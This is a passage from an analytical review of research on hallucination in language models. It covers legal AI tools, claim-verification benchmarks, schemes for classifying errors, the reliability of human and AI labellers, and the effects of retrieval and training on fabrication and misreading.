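The tools in the study are now more than two years old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* names two successors, Protégé from LexisNexis (January 2025) and CoCounsel from Westlaw (August 2025). LexisNexis has softened its language. In *No Surprises*, written for the company, Wellen (2025) says its product "reduces" hallucinations, though she still defines them as fabricated citations, cases or facts.

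The closest later test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), covers a different task. It examined the same two vendors' tools for surveying the laws of all 50 states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. The answer key was based on a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor.

| Tool | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of the relevant laws it found |
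|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best standard retrieval system from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA, a Stanford research tool | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Lexis+ AI mostly missed laws, while Westlaw AI often reported laws that the state didn't have. When asked whether Alaska can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes and cited real but irrelevant sections of the law.

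The comparison probably makes the commercial tools look somewhat worse than they are. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background. The Labor Department's survey also omitted some laws. The researchers corrected for these omissions when scoring STARA, which raised its accuracy to 92%, but they didn't do the same for the commercial tools. Some of the researchers had also helped develop STARA.

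Evidence about the newer research assistants is mostly anecdotal. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" attributed to them. These reports show that misuse of real cases continues, but not how often.

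### Checking one claim against one decision

A legal research tool can fail at searching or at reading. *When Citations Mislead?* tests only reading, by giving a model the full text of a court decision and one short claim about it. The model must label the claim as supported by the decision, contradicted by it or not addressed in it. The test has 3,396 claims about recent decisions by New York's highest court. Language models wrote the claims, some by altering accurate ones. One alteration presents a dissenting judge's view as the court's, and another adds a precedent that the decision never mentions.

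The seven models scored between 81% and 97%. The top scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, had also helped to build the test. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it didn't address. Llama 3.3, a weak model, accepted nearly half of the unaddressed claims, and without it the average is about 10%. But all seven models accepted unaddressed claims more often than contradicted ones. Models showed the same weakness on the trap questions in the RIKER tests.

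At least three of the seven models misjudged each of 290 claims (8.54%), but only eight claims were misjudged by all seven. Comparing several models' verdicts could therefore catch many of the errors.

The researchers read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong and found that the models repeatedly relied on their general knowledge of the law instead of the decision. One claim described an appeal about "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gives only the number of the section that the driver violated. Most of the models marked the claim as supported, apparently because they knew what the section covers.

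The evidence for this pattern is weak, because the study doesn't report how many of the 27 claims fit it. The description of the offence is also correct, and most lawyers would probably accept it as a plain reading of the decision. The pattern becomes harmful when a decision departs from the usual rule, because a model that relies on its general knowledge may then report the usual rule as the court's ruling.

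### A real source that doesn't license the claim

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position: Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose a stricter standard than relevance. A source warrants a legal claim only if it meets five conditions:

- It exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies to the place, court and stage of the case.
- It is current on the date in question.
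- It has the legal force that the answer gives it.

Suppose someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The rule is real and sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but the next provision, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who got the model's answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they still had time to file.

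This answer applies the cited paragraph to a case that the paragraph doesn't cover. It would still pass a check that the citation exists and a check that the rule concerns appeal deadlines. It might even pass a comparison with the cited paragraph, because the 30-day deadline does appear there. In the warehouse scheme, the error is missed evidence if the model never saw the exception. If it did, the error is closer to overstatement, because the model applied a limited rule too broadly.

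Magesh and colleagues used this idea before it had its name, counting a correct answer as misgrounded if its source was overruled or came from the wrong jurisdiction. Taranukhin and Shwartz add a separate judgement for each important claim, and a score for whether the tool should have answered, asked for more facts or warned the user. A tool can't score well by refusing every question, because it would withhold information that the sources support.

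The researchers' evidence is only a demonstration, and they tested no AI system. They wrote six questions and three answers to each, which gave 42 pairs of a claim and a source. Five of the six answers that applied a default rule failed on warrant, although all six passed on existence and relevance. But the researchers had written the answers to produce this contrast. They acknowledge that the pilot can't show how common the problem is, and that their case would be weaker if the new labels rarely changed the verdict on real systems.

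### Have misused cases replaced invented ones?

The evidence suggests that most of the remaining errors in tools connected to a legal database involve real sources. This is to be expected, because software can look up a citation and remove it if no such case exists, but it can't tell whether a case supports a sentence without interpreting both.

Misuse of real cases can make up a larger share of errors without becoming more common. Suppose a model writes 100 citations, of which 10 are invented and 10 misuse a real case. If a database check removes nine of the invented citations, misuse rises from 50% to 91% of errors, though the model still misuses 10 cases. No study here counts both kinds of error in the same tool with and without its database, so the size of the shift is unknown.

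General chatbots still invent citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The drafts contained over 8,000 case citations, and a citation counted as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference. The rate fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

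Automatic checkers are also better at catching invented citations than misused ones. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It reliably found non-existent cases but caught only 83.2% of misrepresented cases and 52.8% of wrong page references. Its overall scores imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, though a few of these may have been genuine mistakes in the original briefs. A lawyer would have to open each flagged case to check whether the warning was correct.

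## Why studies disagree on the share of invention: categories, labellers and question mix

The studies described so far differ widely on how much of a model's error is invention. They also counted different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Evidence base | Unit counted | Categories | Who labelled | Share of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roig | Generated business documents | Question with no answer in the documents | Correct or invented | A program | About 25% for the median model at 32K |
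| Guo and colleagues | Archive of office documents | Question | Five causes of failure | The researchers | Under 12% for the stronger models, about 40% for small ones |
| Asgari and colleagues | Transcripts of consultations | Sentence in a note | Four types of hallucination, plus omissions | Doctors | 43% of hallucinations |
| Fox and colleagues | Medical consultations | Confirmed finding | 17 groups | AI models | About 25% of the sorted findings |
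| Hagar and colleagues | 300 documents on TikTok | Hallucination | Type and severity | One researcher | Several of about 36 |
| Magesh and colleagues | Legal databases | Answer | Incorrect or misgrounded | The researchers | Not counted separately |
| Heyman and Zylberberg | List of connections in the prompt | Wrong "impossible" answer | Explained by an added connection, or not | The researchers | 12% to 94%, depending on the model |
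| Fei and colleagues | The system's own code, logs and data | Report, or failure label | 45 types | An AI judge | 26% of reports, 1.7% of labels |

These percentages have different denominators, so ranking them makes no sense. Even a single study can give several shares for the same errors. The 82 fabricated sentences in the clinical notes are 43% of the hallucinations but 0.6% of all sentences. If the 1,712 omissions also count as errors, the fabricated sentences make up 4% of all errors.

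A common denominator would help, but the shares would still differ because the studies sort errors by different rules, use different labellers and ask different mixes of questions.

### Where the categories come from

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built their categories from scientists' complaints about answers to questions on the scientists' own papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about nine papers. A search component picked out sentences from the papers and passed them to Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model, which was told to use nothing else.

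The scientists and a model developer then commented on the answers, and their comments produced 49 distinct codes. Both sides contributed 20 of these, the developer alone 14, and the scientists alone 15, so either side working alone would have missed about 30% of the codes. The team merged the codes into seven categories, which contain 20 error patterns after a second round with other scientists. One answer can have several codes.

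The schema defines hallucination broadly, as plausible information that is incorrect or completely fabricated. In one answer, the system expanded the "BVI" in "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem", when BVI stands for "Blade Vortex Interaction". Under the schema, this is hallucinated terminology, but it could just as well be a pattern-matching error, since the abbreviation is real and the system gave it a wrong but familiar-sounding meaning.

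Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, let a language model create the categories. ErrorMap is the method, and ErrorAtlas is the list of categories it produced. The labelling model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, works as follows:

1. It reads a question, a wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models.
2. It lists what a correct solution needs and checks the wrong answer against each point.
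3. It writes a short label for the first major error.
4. It groups the labels into categories and assigns each error to exactly one.

The researchers ran this on about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and obtained 17 categories. Most of the datasets test skills such as mathematics, coding and medical knowledge, not reading from a closed file. The largest category, at 15.6%, is "missing required element", for answers that leave out something the question asked for.

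Fabrication has no category of its own. It belongs mainly in "factual error", which accounts for 5.7% of failures and also includes ordinary inaccuracies. Fabrication could still exceed 5.7%, because an invented detail could also be labelled "incorrect identification" or "irrelevant content".

The "factual error" category also depends on how the researchers built the list. When they repeated the process with a smaller model and half as many failures, the new list had no counterpart to it. They made both changes at once, so either could be the reason.

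A third approach assigns the type of error before the model answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, wrote or collected 9,448 test items, each meant to test one stage of producing an answer. Some items test memory, where the model may have learned something false or never learned the fact. Others test whether it follows instructions or reasons correctly from the information it has. Any wrong answer is counted as the type of error its item was meant to test.

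This way, labellers don't have to guess at causes, but the label describes the question rather than the answer. For example, PRISM puts its 642 summarising items in the reasoning group, so a quotation that a model invents in one of those summaries counts as a reasoning error.

### Labelling two answers from the warehouse file

Two answers about the missing drills show how much the choice of scheme matters. The first is "The door log shows Pratt carrying the drills out at 02:14," but the log records only that badge 17 opened the door. The second is "The warehouse dismissed Voss in December, and he hired a van on the night of the theft." The file records that Voss left in December, but not why.

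| Scheme | Pratt "carrying the drills out" | Voss "dismissed" |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse checks | Fabrication, because the answer attributes to the log something it doesn't contain | Semantic misreading of "left", or fabrication of a dismissal |
| Expert schema | Misinterpretation and hallucinated content | Wrong detail and hallucinated content |
| ErrorAtlas | Factual error or logical reasoning error, but not both | Factual error |
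| PRISM | Reasoning error | Reasoning error |

None of the three teams designed its scheme for a theft file, so these labels are approximate. But two of the errors here can count as inventions under the expert schema, and none do under PRISM. ErrorAtlas's labels don't show how many are inventions, because its "factual error" category covers both inventions and inaccuracies.

The warehouse checks don't settle the matter either. A reader can trace both statements to a passage, one to the log entry and the other to the word "left", so both would be misreadings under the test applied earlier to clinical notes. Either rule is reasonable, but a study's share of fabrication means little unless the study states which rule it used.

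### What human and AI labellers miss

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested their schema with ten more scientists, who each asked twelve questions about three of their own papers. The scientists first commented freely on the answers, then went through them again with a checklist based on the schema.

Without the checklist, all ten noticed that the model had misinterpreted a paper. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as a false author or page number, and only by chance, because the scientist's own name was wrong. With the checklist, eight did, according to the study's table, though its text names only five. These figures count scientists, not errors, so they don't show what share of the errors were fabrications. But they suggest that a study based on free comments could find almost no invented citations in answers where a study with a checklist would find many.

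AI labellers overlook a different kind of invention. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to list every statement in a summary that its source text didn't support. The best of these now-dated models achieved an F1 score of 0.67, which combines the share of real errors a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

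The errors the models most often missed were additions that happened to be true. In one example, an article reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, although the article doesn't. When the researchers replaced undetected true additions with similar false ones, such as a different city, the detector caught 88.1% of them. The source text supported neither version, so the detector was apparently relying partly on information from its training.

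A labelling model may draw on its training data and mark a true statement as supported when the supplied evidence doesn't contain it. If the study counts true additions as inventions, this lowers the measured share of fabrication. The effect is probably strongest for well-known subjects, where the facts are in the training data of both the writing model and the labelling model. RIKER avoids the problem because its facts are fictional and a program marks the answers.

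The study also shows how incomplete human labels can be. It started from a dataset in which people had explained the errors in each summary. After a model suggested further errors and the researchers checked them, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the original labellers had marked as consistent with the source, 128 contained an error. The researchers left out summaries that were almost entirely fabricated, so their results don't show how well detectors catch those.

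Labellers can also report inventions that aren't there. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks reviewers' claims about a scientific paper against the paper itself. As a control, they took 500 claims directly from papers, so the correct verdict was always "supported". They then examined 150 cases in which one of five models gave a different verdict.

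- In 83 cases (55.3%), the model was too strict. It had the right passage but rejected the claim because a small detail, such as an exact count, wasn't repeated word for word.
- In 54 cases (36.0%), the search hadn't retrieved the supporting passage, so the model correctly reported that the text it had did not contain the claim.
- In 13 cases (8.7%), the output was malformed and contained no readable verdict.

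Every claim in this control was supported, so the review can't show how often the models accept unsupported claims. The sample also included 30 errors from each model, regardless of how many it made, so the percentages don't describe a typical checker.

Even a fairly low rate of false alarms can distort the measured share of fabrication. The most accurate combination of model and search method accepted 90.4% of the supported claims. Suppose a checker that accepts supported statements at that rate is run on 1,000 statements, 980 supported and 20 invented. It would reject about 94 supported statements. Even if it caught all 20 inventions, more than four in five of its warnings would be wrong.

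Fabrication looks rarer than it is when labellers miss content the model added, and more common when they judge too strictly or fail to find the supporting text. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### What agreement figures show

Studies often support their labels by reporting how well two labellers agreed. Raw agreement is the share of items that received the same label from both. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

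κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both labellers assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they really did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Peisakhovsky and colleagues report a raw agreement of 0.88 and a kappa of 0.73 on 150 examples, which implies a p_e of about 0.56.

Raw agreement is particularly misleading for a rare category such as fabrication. Suppose two labellers each find five fabrications among 100 errors, but never the same ones. They agree that the other 90 errors are not fabrications, so their raw agreement is 90%. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is slightly below zero.

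In a scheme with many categories, even a high overall kappa can hide disagreement about the fabrication label, because it mostly reflects agreement on the common categories. A study of invention therefore needs to report agreement on that label separately, which Fei and colleagues, for example, don't do.

Two labellers can also agree almost perfectly without measuring what a reader cares about. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues labelled 800 real reviewer claims twice, once from the authors' replies to the reviewer and once from the manuscript. Both times they used the same two AI models and a person to settle disagreements. On 300 of the claims labelled from the replies, two human annotators reached a kappa of about 0.96, and the automated labels matched theirs 90.3% of the time.

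But the two sets of labels agree on only 175 of the 800 claims, or 22%. Given how often each label occurs in the two sets, chance alone would produce about 20%, so kappa is close to zero. The high kappa for the labels of authors' replies shows that people can apply those labels consistently, but the replies are evidently a poor guide to what the manuscript supports. Many criticisms also can't be settled from a manuscript, and 359 of the claims are labelled "not determined" in the second set.

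AI labels can also change with the wording of the instructions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the prompt for their labelling model and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 25% of the pairs, the two labels named different errors. A second model had judged about 91% of the original explanations correct. Both results can hold because a wrong answer can have more than one plausible explanation, and a judge shown only one has little basis for rejecting it.

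### How the mix of questions changes the share

Even with perfect labels, the share of fabrication depends on how many of the questions have no answer in the file. Let u be the share of unanswerable questions and f the fabrication rate on them. On answerable questions, let g be the fabrication rate and m the misinterpretation rate. Then:

fabrication's share of errors = (uf + (1 − u)g) / (uf + (1 − u)(g + m))

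The numerator counts fabrications on both kinds of question, and the denominator adds misinterpretations. Suppose g is 1% and m is 10%. The table gives the share for a cautious model that invents answers to 5% of unanswerable questions, and for one that invents answers to 25%, about the median in RIKER at 32K. The numbers are illustrative, since no study has measured all four quantities for the same model.

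| Share of unanswerable questions (u) | Fabrication's share of errors if f = 5% | Fabrication's share of errors if f = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 13% | 27% |
| 20% | 18% | 42% |
| 50% | 38% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Within each column, the model's behaviour stays the same and only the test changes. With f at 25%, fabrication accounts for most errors once about 26% of the questions are unanswerable. With f at 5%, the threshold is about 64%.

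The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Each answer is either acceptable or contains exactly one error.
- Every error on an unanswerable question is a fabrication. In practice, a model may copy a real fact about the wrong person, as it could on RIKER's traps.
- The rates stay the same when the mix changes. A model that meets many unanswerable questions in one conversation might become more cautious.
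- The only errors on answerable questions are fabrication and misinterpretation. Missed evidence and needless abstention don't count.

The last assumption matters a great deal. With u = 20% and f = 25%, fabrication's share falls from 42% to 27% if the model also misses evidence on 10% of answerable questions.

The formula removes much of the apparent conflict between the archive test and RIKER. Every question in the archive test has an answer, so u is zero and f has no effect on the result. A model could invent an answer to every unanswerable question and still do well on this test. The archive test also excludes questions that proved too easy, which raises the error rates and may not raise g and m equally. RIKER's fabrication rate measures only f. The two studies tested different models, so they can't show whether a single model would do well on one test and badly on the other.

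The instructions matter as well as the questions. Kim and colleagues gave two small models factual questions without documents, repeated each question in different words, and sorted the questions that the models had first answered wrongly into three categories. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If every answer was wrong, they called the error a confabulation if no answer expressed doubt, and classed it as expressed uncertainty if at least one did.

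When the prompts asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added a version of the prompt that allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% of errors and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The share of semantic illusions hardly changed.

This exaggerates how much the models improved, because one admission of doubt in any version of the prompt changes the label, even though the model's answer to the original prompt is still confident and wrong. But the result shows that a study can greatly reduce its count of confident inventions just by allowing "I don't know" in one of its prompts.

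### Why written reasoning is weak evidence of a cause

Many labellers read the model's written reasoning to decide why it made an error. This is better than guessing from the final answer, but the model generated the reasoning too, and it isn't a record of the calculation behind the answer. Wu and colleagues point out that step-by-step explanations can look plausible without reflecting the information a model relied on.

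Suppose a model blames Pratt, the night guard, and explains that his badge opened the door. It may have relied on the log, or it may have picked him because guards are common suspects in such stories and cited the log afterwards. The owner could test this by deleting the log entry and asking again. If the model still blames Pratt, the log wasn't necessary for its conclusion. Heyman and Zylberberg also tested a cause directly, using targeted graphs, so their evidence is stronger than an explanation alone.

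A log of the documents a model opened is more reliable than the model's own explanations, but it can't show how the model used those documents, which we need to know to tell a misreading from an invention.

The labeller can also misread the reasoning. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give an example based on a 1931 speech in which Stalin warned that Russia had suffered "continual beatings" because it was backward. DeepSeek V3 had to choose which later foreign policy decision this idea supports. It chose the launch of the Sputnik satellite, but the reference answer is the creation of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance.

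The labelling model diagnosed a misinterpretation of the historical context. As part of its evidence, it wrote that DeepSeek "never mentions the Warsaw Pact", but DeepSeek had discussed the pact as one of the ten options and rejected it. The diagnosis may still be right. The labelling model had also been told from the start that the answer was wrong, which may make it easier to find fault with reasoning that was partly sensible.

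Some answers come with no reasoning. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out many tasks where models give only a label or a short answer, because their method had too little to analyse. Such a study measures errors in answers that include reasoning, and these may not be typical of other errors.

### What a study should report

For its share of fabrication to be comparable with another study's, a study should report at least the following:

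1. **Counts.** It should give the number of questions or statements, the number of errors and the number of fabrications, so that a reader can calculate the share with any denominator.
2. **Separate rates for answerable and unanswerable questions.** With u, f, g and m, a reader can recalculate the share for the mix of questions they expect. Missed evidence and needless abstentions need their own rates.
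3. **A rule for borderline cases.** The definition of fabrication should cover true facts from outside the file, real facts attached to the wrong thing, and findings that the model made earlier and then forgot. It should also state whether one answer can have several labels.
4. **The labellers and what they saw.** This includes whether they read the reasoning or a log of the documents opened, how well they agreed on fabrication in particular, and how often they missed planted inventions or rejected supported statements.
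5. **The instructions on abstention.** The study should quote what it told the model about saying "I don't know" and explain how it scored that answer.

Of the studies in the first table, Roig's comes closest to meeting the second requirement, because it reports accuracy on answerable questions separately from fabrication on the traps. But it doesn't divide the wrong answers to answerable questions into inventions and misreadings, so g and m remain unknown.

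## What a fixed set of documents changes

People who give a model a fixed set of documents usually hope it will stop inventing things. Documents can help in three ways, each against different errors.

A fixed set of documents supplies missing facts. Without the warehouse file, a model asked whose badge opened the loading door can only refuse or invent an answer. With the file, it can look up the badge in the door log, so it should be much less likely to invent an answer, but it can now misread the log. Misreading should therefore make up a larger share of the errors, even if the total falls.

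A fixed set of documents makes a model's statements checkable. Checking them can reduce the number of errors that reach a reader, though it doesn't change what the model writes. It works best against fabrication and less well against misreading and over-trust.

A fixed set of documents also lets a model answer that the information is absent. "The file does not show who took the drills" is a correct answer that a reader can verify. A model that gives such answers will fabricate and overstate less, but it has to detect when the evidence is insufficient. The documents themselves don't make it better at detecting this or at reading.

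### Copying and recalling

Most language models consist of many layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the model can copy a name from a document into its answer. Feed-forward networks process each position separately and seem to hold much of what the model learned in training. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) summarises interpretability research by Sun and colleagues (2025), according to which a model departs from its documents when recall through the feed-forward networks outweighs copying through attention.

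This would explain why a model restores the usual name in an altered text, or ignores a new definition in the prompt. It explains other errors less well. Stronger copying would not have prevented the model from naming Eleanor de Bohun as her own son's aunt, because it took the name from the text. Nor would it prevent a model from repeating a faulty door log, which the model has already copied perfectly.

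Test scores also suggest that recalling facts and using documents are partly separate abilities. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on factual questions from memory and on longer tasks with a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash from memory (57.1% to 30.7%) but lower with documents (36.2% to 69.9%). Recall scores alone would therefore be a poor basis for choosing between the two for document work.

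### The same questions with and without documents

In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions with and without documents to measure what the documents add. Doctoral students wrote research questions based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025 and listed the concepts, such as theorems or formulas, that each answer requires. They also collected an average of 6.5 documents per question, some explaining the required concepts and the rest serving as distractors on the same topic. No document contains the answer, so the model has to work it out.

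Fourteen models answered under four conditions. The table shows the averages and four of the models.

| | No documents | Relevant documents | Relevant documents and distractors | Concepts only, no documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 models | 55.9% | 62.9% | 51.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | 71.4% | 71.1% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 64.8% | 66.0% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2% | 68.3% | 53.7% | 80.9% |
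| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3% | 52.0% | 40.0% | 72.4% |

Relevant documents helped every model, by seven points on average. Adding the distractors then lowered scores by nearly 12 points, and 12 of the 14 models did worse with the full set than with no documents. Ying and colleagues think that when documents are present, models often abandon a workable line of reasoning and fail to build a new one from the text. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, also found that supplying longer text brings in irrelevant material that lowers performance.

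Distraction may not explain the whole loss. Ying and colleagues shortened long inputs to 30,000 characters by cutting out the middle. If that limit applied to all the documents together, adding distractors would have pushed relevant passages out of the prompt, and some models would have failed because the evidence was missing. GPT-5.2 lost only 0.3 points when distractors were added, so the problem is not universal.

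The 55.9% score without documents is surprisingly high, because the students kept only questions that a model had failed three times without help. The tested models may have been stronger than the ones used for screening, or the AI grader may have been more lenient than the students. Either way, these documents had less to add than a private file would, since a model can't recall or deduce whose badge opened a particular door without seeing the record.

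The models scored 12.5 points higher when given a list of the right concepts than when given documents that explain those concepts. That difference is roughly how much they lose by having to find the useful ideas in the text. Even with the list, they got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

An AI model also labelled samples of 50 wrong answers from each of five models. On average, 39 of the 50 lacked a necessary concept without documents, 34 with relevant documents, and 40 with distractors. Answers that misused a concept rose from about three without documents to four with relevant ones and seven with the full set. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the expectation that documents create opportunities for misreading. None of the labels covers invented evidence, so the study can't show whether documents reduced fabrication.

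### Text that is relevant but not enough

A passage can be closely related to a question without answering it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the supplied text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give an example in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a later summary of this work for Google. Their question asks which laboratory had the room that the web's "404" error is named after. A passage saying that the room was at CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what a 404 error means is relevant but insufficient.

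A text can be sufficient without being true. The story about the room is widely regarded as a myth, but the second passage still meets the definition because it supports an answer. A sufficiency test can therefore help with fabrication and overstatement, but it doesn't catch cases where a model trusts a single false document too much.

Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 on three sets of questions, with and without retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without the text and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%.

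Much of this decline is desirable, because the text often contained the answer. The results for insufficient text are more worrying. Google's small Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. The questions with insufficient text may have been harder, which would account for some of the increase. But the related text also seems to have made the model more likely to answer. RIKER's trap questions create much the same situation, because the models are given many similar leases, none of which contains the answer.

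The study calls every wrong answer a hallucination, whether the model invented it or took it from the wrong sentence. It also accepts right answers from memory, which would not count if every answer had to come from a fixed set of documents. When the text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Some of these answers came from training, some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some combined a partial clue in the text with outside knowledge.

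Refusing to answer whenever the text is insufficient would lose those correct answers, so Joren and colleagues tried a more selective method. One model labels the text as sufficient or not, and the answering model estimates how likely its answer is to be right. The method combines the two in a simple statistical formula and withholds answers that are probably wrong. This increased the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%, although it did no better than the confidence estimate alone for Gemma on the MuSiQue question set. The researchers also trained models on examples where the answer was "I don't know", but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

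The simpler rule of refusing when the text is insufficient suits a fixed set of documents better, because a reader couldn't trace the correct answers it would lose to those documents anyway. The rule still depends on correctly labelling the text as sufficient or insufficient. The best labelling model was right on 93% of 115 test examples, but each had at most a few pages of text, and judging a whole archive would be harder.

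If the missing facts are elsewhere in the collection, the software can search again for them, whereas a refusal would only report that they are missing. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a system that keeps searching until it has enough text. For example, a document about a project may give only the ID number of its server, so the system must search again for the server's specifications.

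### Training a model to follow the record

The interventions so far leave the model itself unchanged. Tamo and colleagues instead trained small models to base their answers on the evidence, using 3,700 intensive-care cases. From a patient's notes, the model lists five heart diagnoses and explains each one. It writes eight versions for each patient, and training makes the versions with higher rewards more likely:

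reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

The format score is 1 if a program can read the output. Correctness is the share of the top three diagnoses that match the hospital's codes. For grounding, a separate model compares each explanation with the sections of the patient's record. It takes the probability that a section supports the explanation, subtracts the probability that the section contradicts it, and keeps the result furthest from zero across all sections. The reward rescales this result to between 0 and 1.

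The researchers compared the method with Self-RAG, in which the model reviews its own diagnoses and, if unsure, revises them using passages it retrieves from cardiology texts. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B on 1,000 new patients. The paper reports some of these shares directly, and the others are calculated from its figures.

| Diagnosis | Untrained | Self-RAG | EvidenceRL |
|---|---|---|---|
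| Right, and the record supports the explanation | 32% | 26% | 62% |
| Right, but with weak or contradictory evidence | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Wrong, and the record contradicts the explanation | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| Wrong, with only weak evidence either way | 11% | 11% | 3% |
| Wrong, although the record seems to support the explanation | 34% | 28% | 24% |

Tamo and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of correct diagnoses that the record supports. It was 72.5% for the untrained model, 59.6% with Self-RAG and 87.5% after training. Retrieval lowered this model's faithfulness, perhaps because general cardiology texts distracted it from the patient's own notes. It raised faithfulness in some other models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, from 56.6% to 62.7%.

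The paper uses "hallucination" only for the third row of the table, wrong diagnoses that the record contradicts. This is closer to misinterpretation than to fabrication, so the most obvious misinterpretations fell sharply. But the last row fell much less. After training, about four in five of the remaining wrong diagnoses had an explanation that the record seemed to support. The grounding reward doesn't discourage such errors, because a model can cite real findings and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. (Some may also be reasonable diagnoses that the hospital's codes left out.)

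The improvement is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the model that scored grounding during training also scored the results. With a different scoring model, the share of correct, supported diagnoses rose by 1 to 16 points across five trained models, and the share of wrong, contradicted diagnoses fell by only 0.3 to 1.8 points. The second scoring model had no medical training, so it may have missed real improvements.

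One of the paper's examples shows how unreliable the grounding score can be. A patient had a heart attack, according to the hospital's codes. The trained model's first diagnosis was "myocardial ischemia", a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and another version's was "NSTEMI", a type of heart attack. Both explanations cited the patient's high level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The explanation for myocardial ischemia scored 0.93 and the one for NSTEMI scored −0.35, although NSTEMI is closer to the hospital's diagnosis.

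The method also worked on questions from the US bar exam, where Llama 3.1 8B's faithfulness rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. Its accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, a difference well within the margin of error for 173 questions. Training seems to have changed how the model justified its answers more than how often it was right.

### Checking a report against its evidence

In *DeepFaith*, Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026) reduced both invention and misreading without retraining the model. Their system writes reports on cyberattacks from the output of automated defence software. It first turns that output into labelled text, including the likely stage of the attack, the key times, the events and the reason for the software's response. It then prompts the model to make only claims that this text supports. A checker splits the report into separate claims and checks each one against the evidence.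 If fewer than 80% have a match, the model writes the report again.

The researchers compared 200 reports with those the same model, LLaMA-2-13B, wrote from less organised input and without these rules. Hallucinated events fell from 21.4% to 6.1%. Temporal errors, such as events in the wrong order, fell by a smaller proportion, from 25.8% to 11.2%, so misinterpretation fell too. However, temporal errors also include missing times, which are omissions rather than misreadings.

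The checker accounted for only part of the improvement. Without it, 14% of claims lacked support, compared with 8% for the full system and 32% for the plain prompt. Most of the benefit apparently came from organising the evidence and instructing the model to stay within it. Removing the key times lowered the accuracy of the reported timeline more than removing any other part of the system, which suggests that the model made fewer mistakes about time when it didn't have to work out the order itself.

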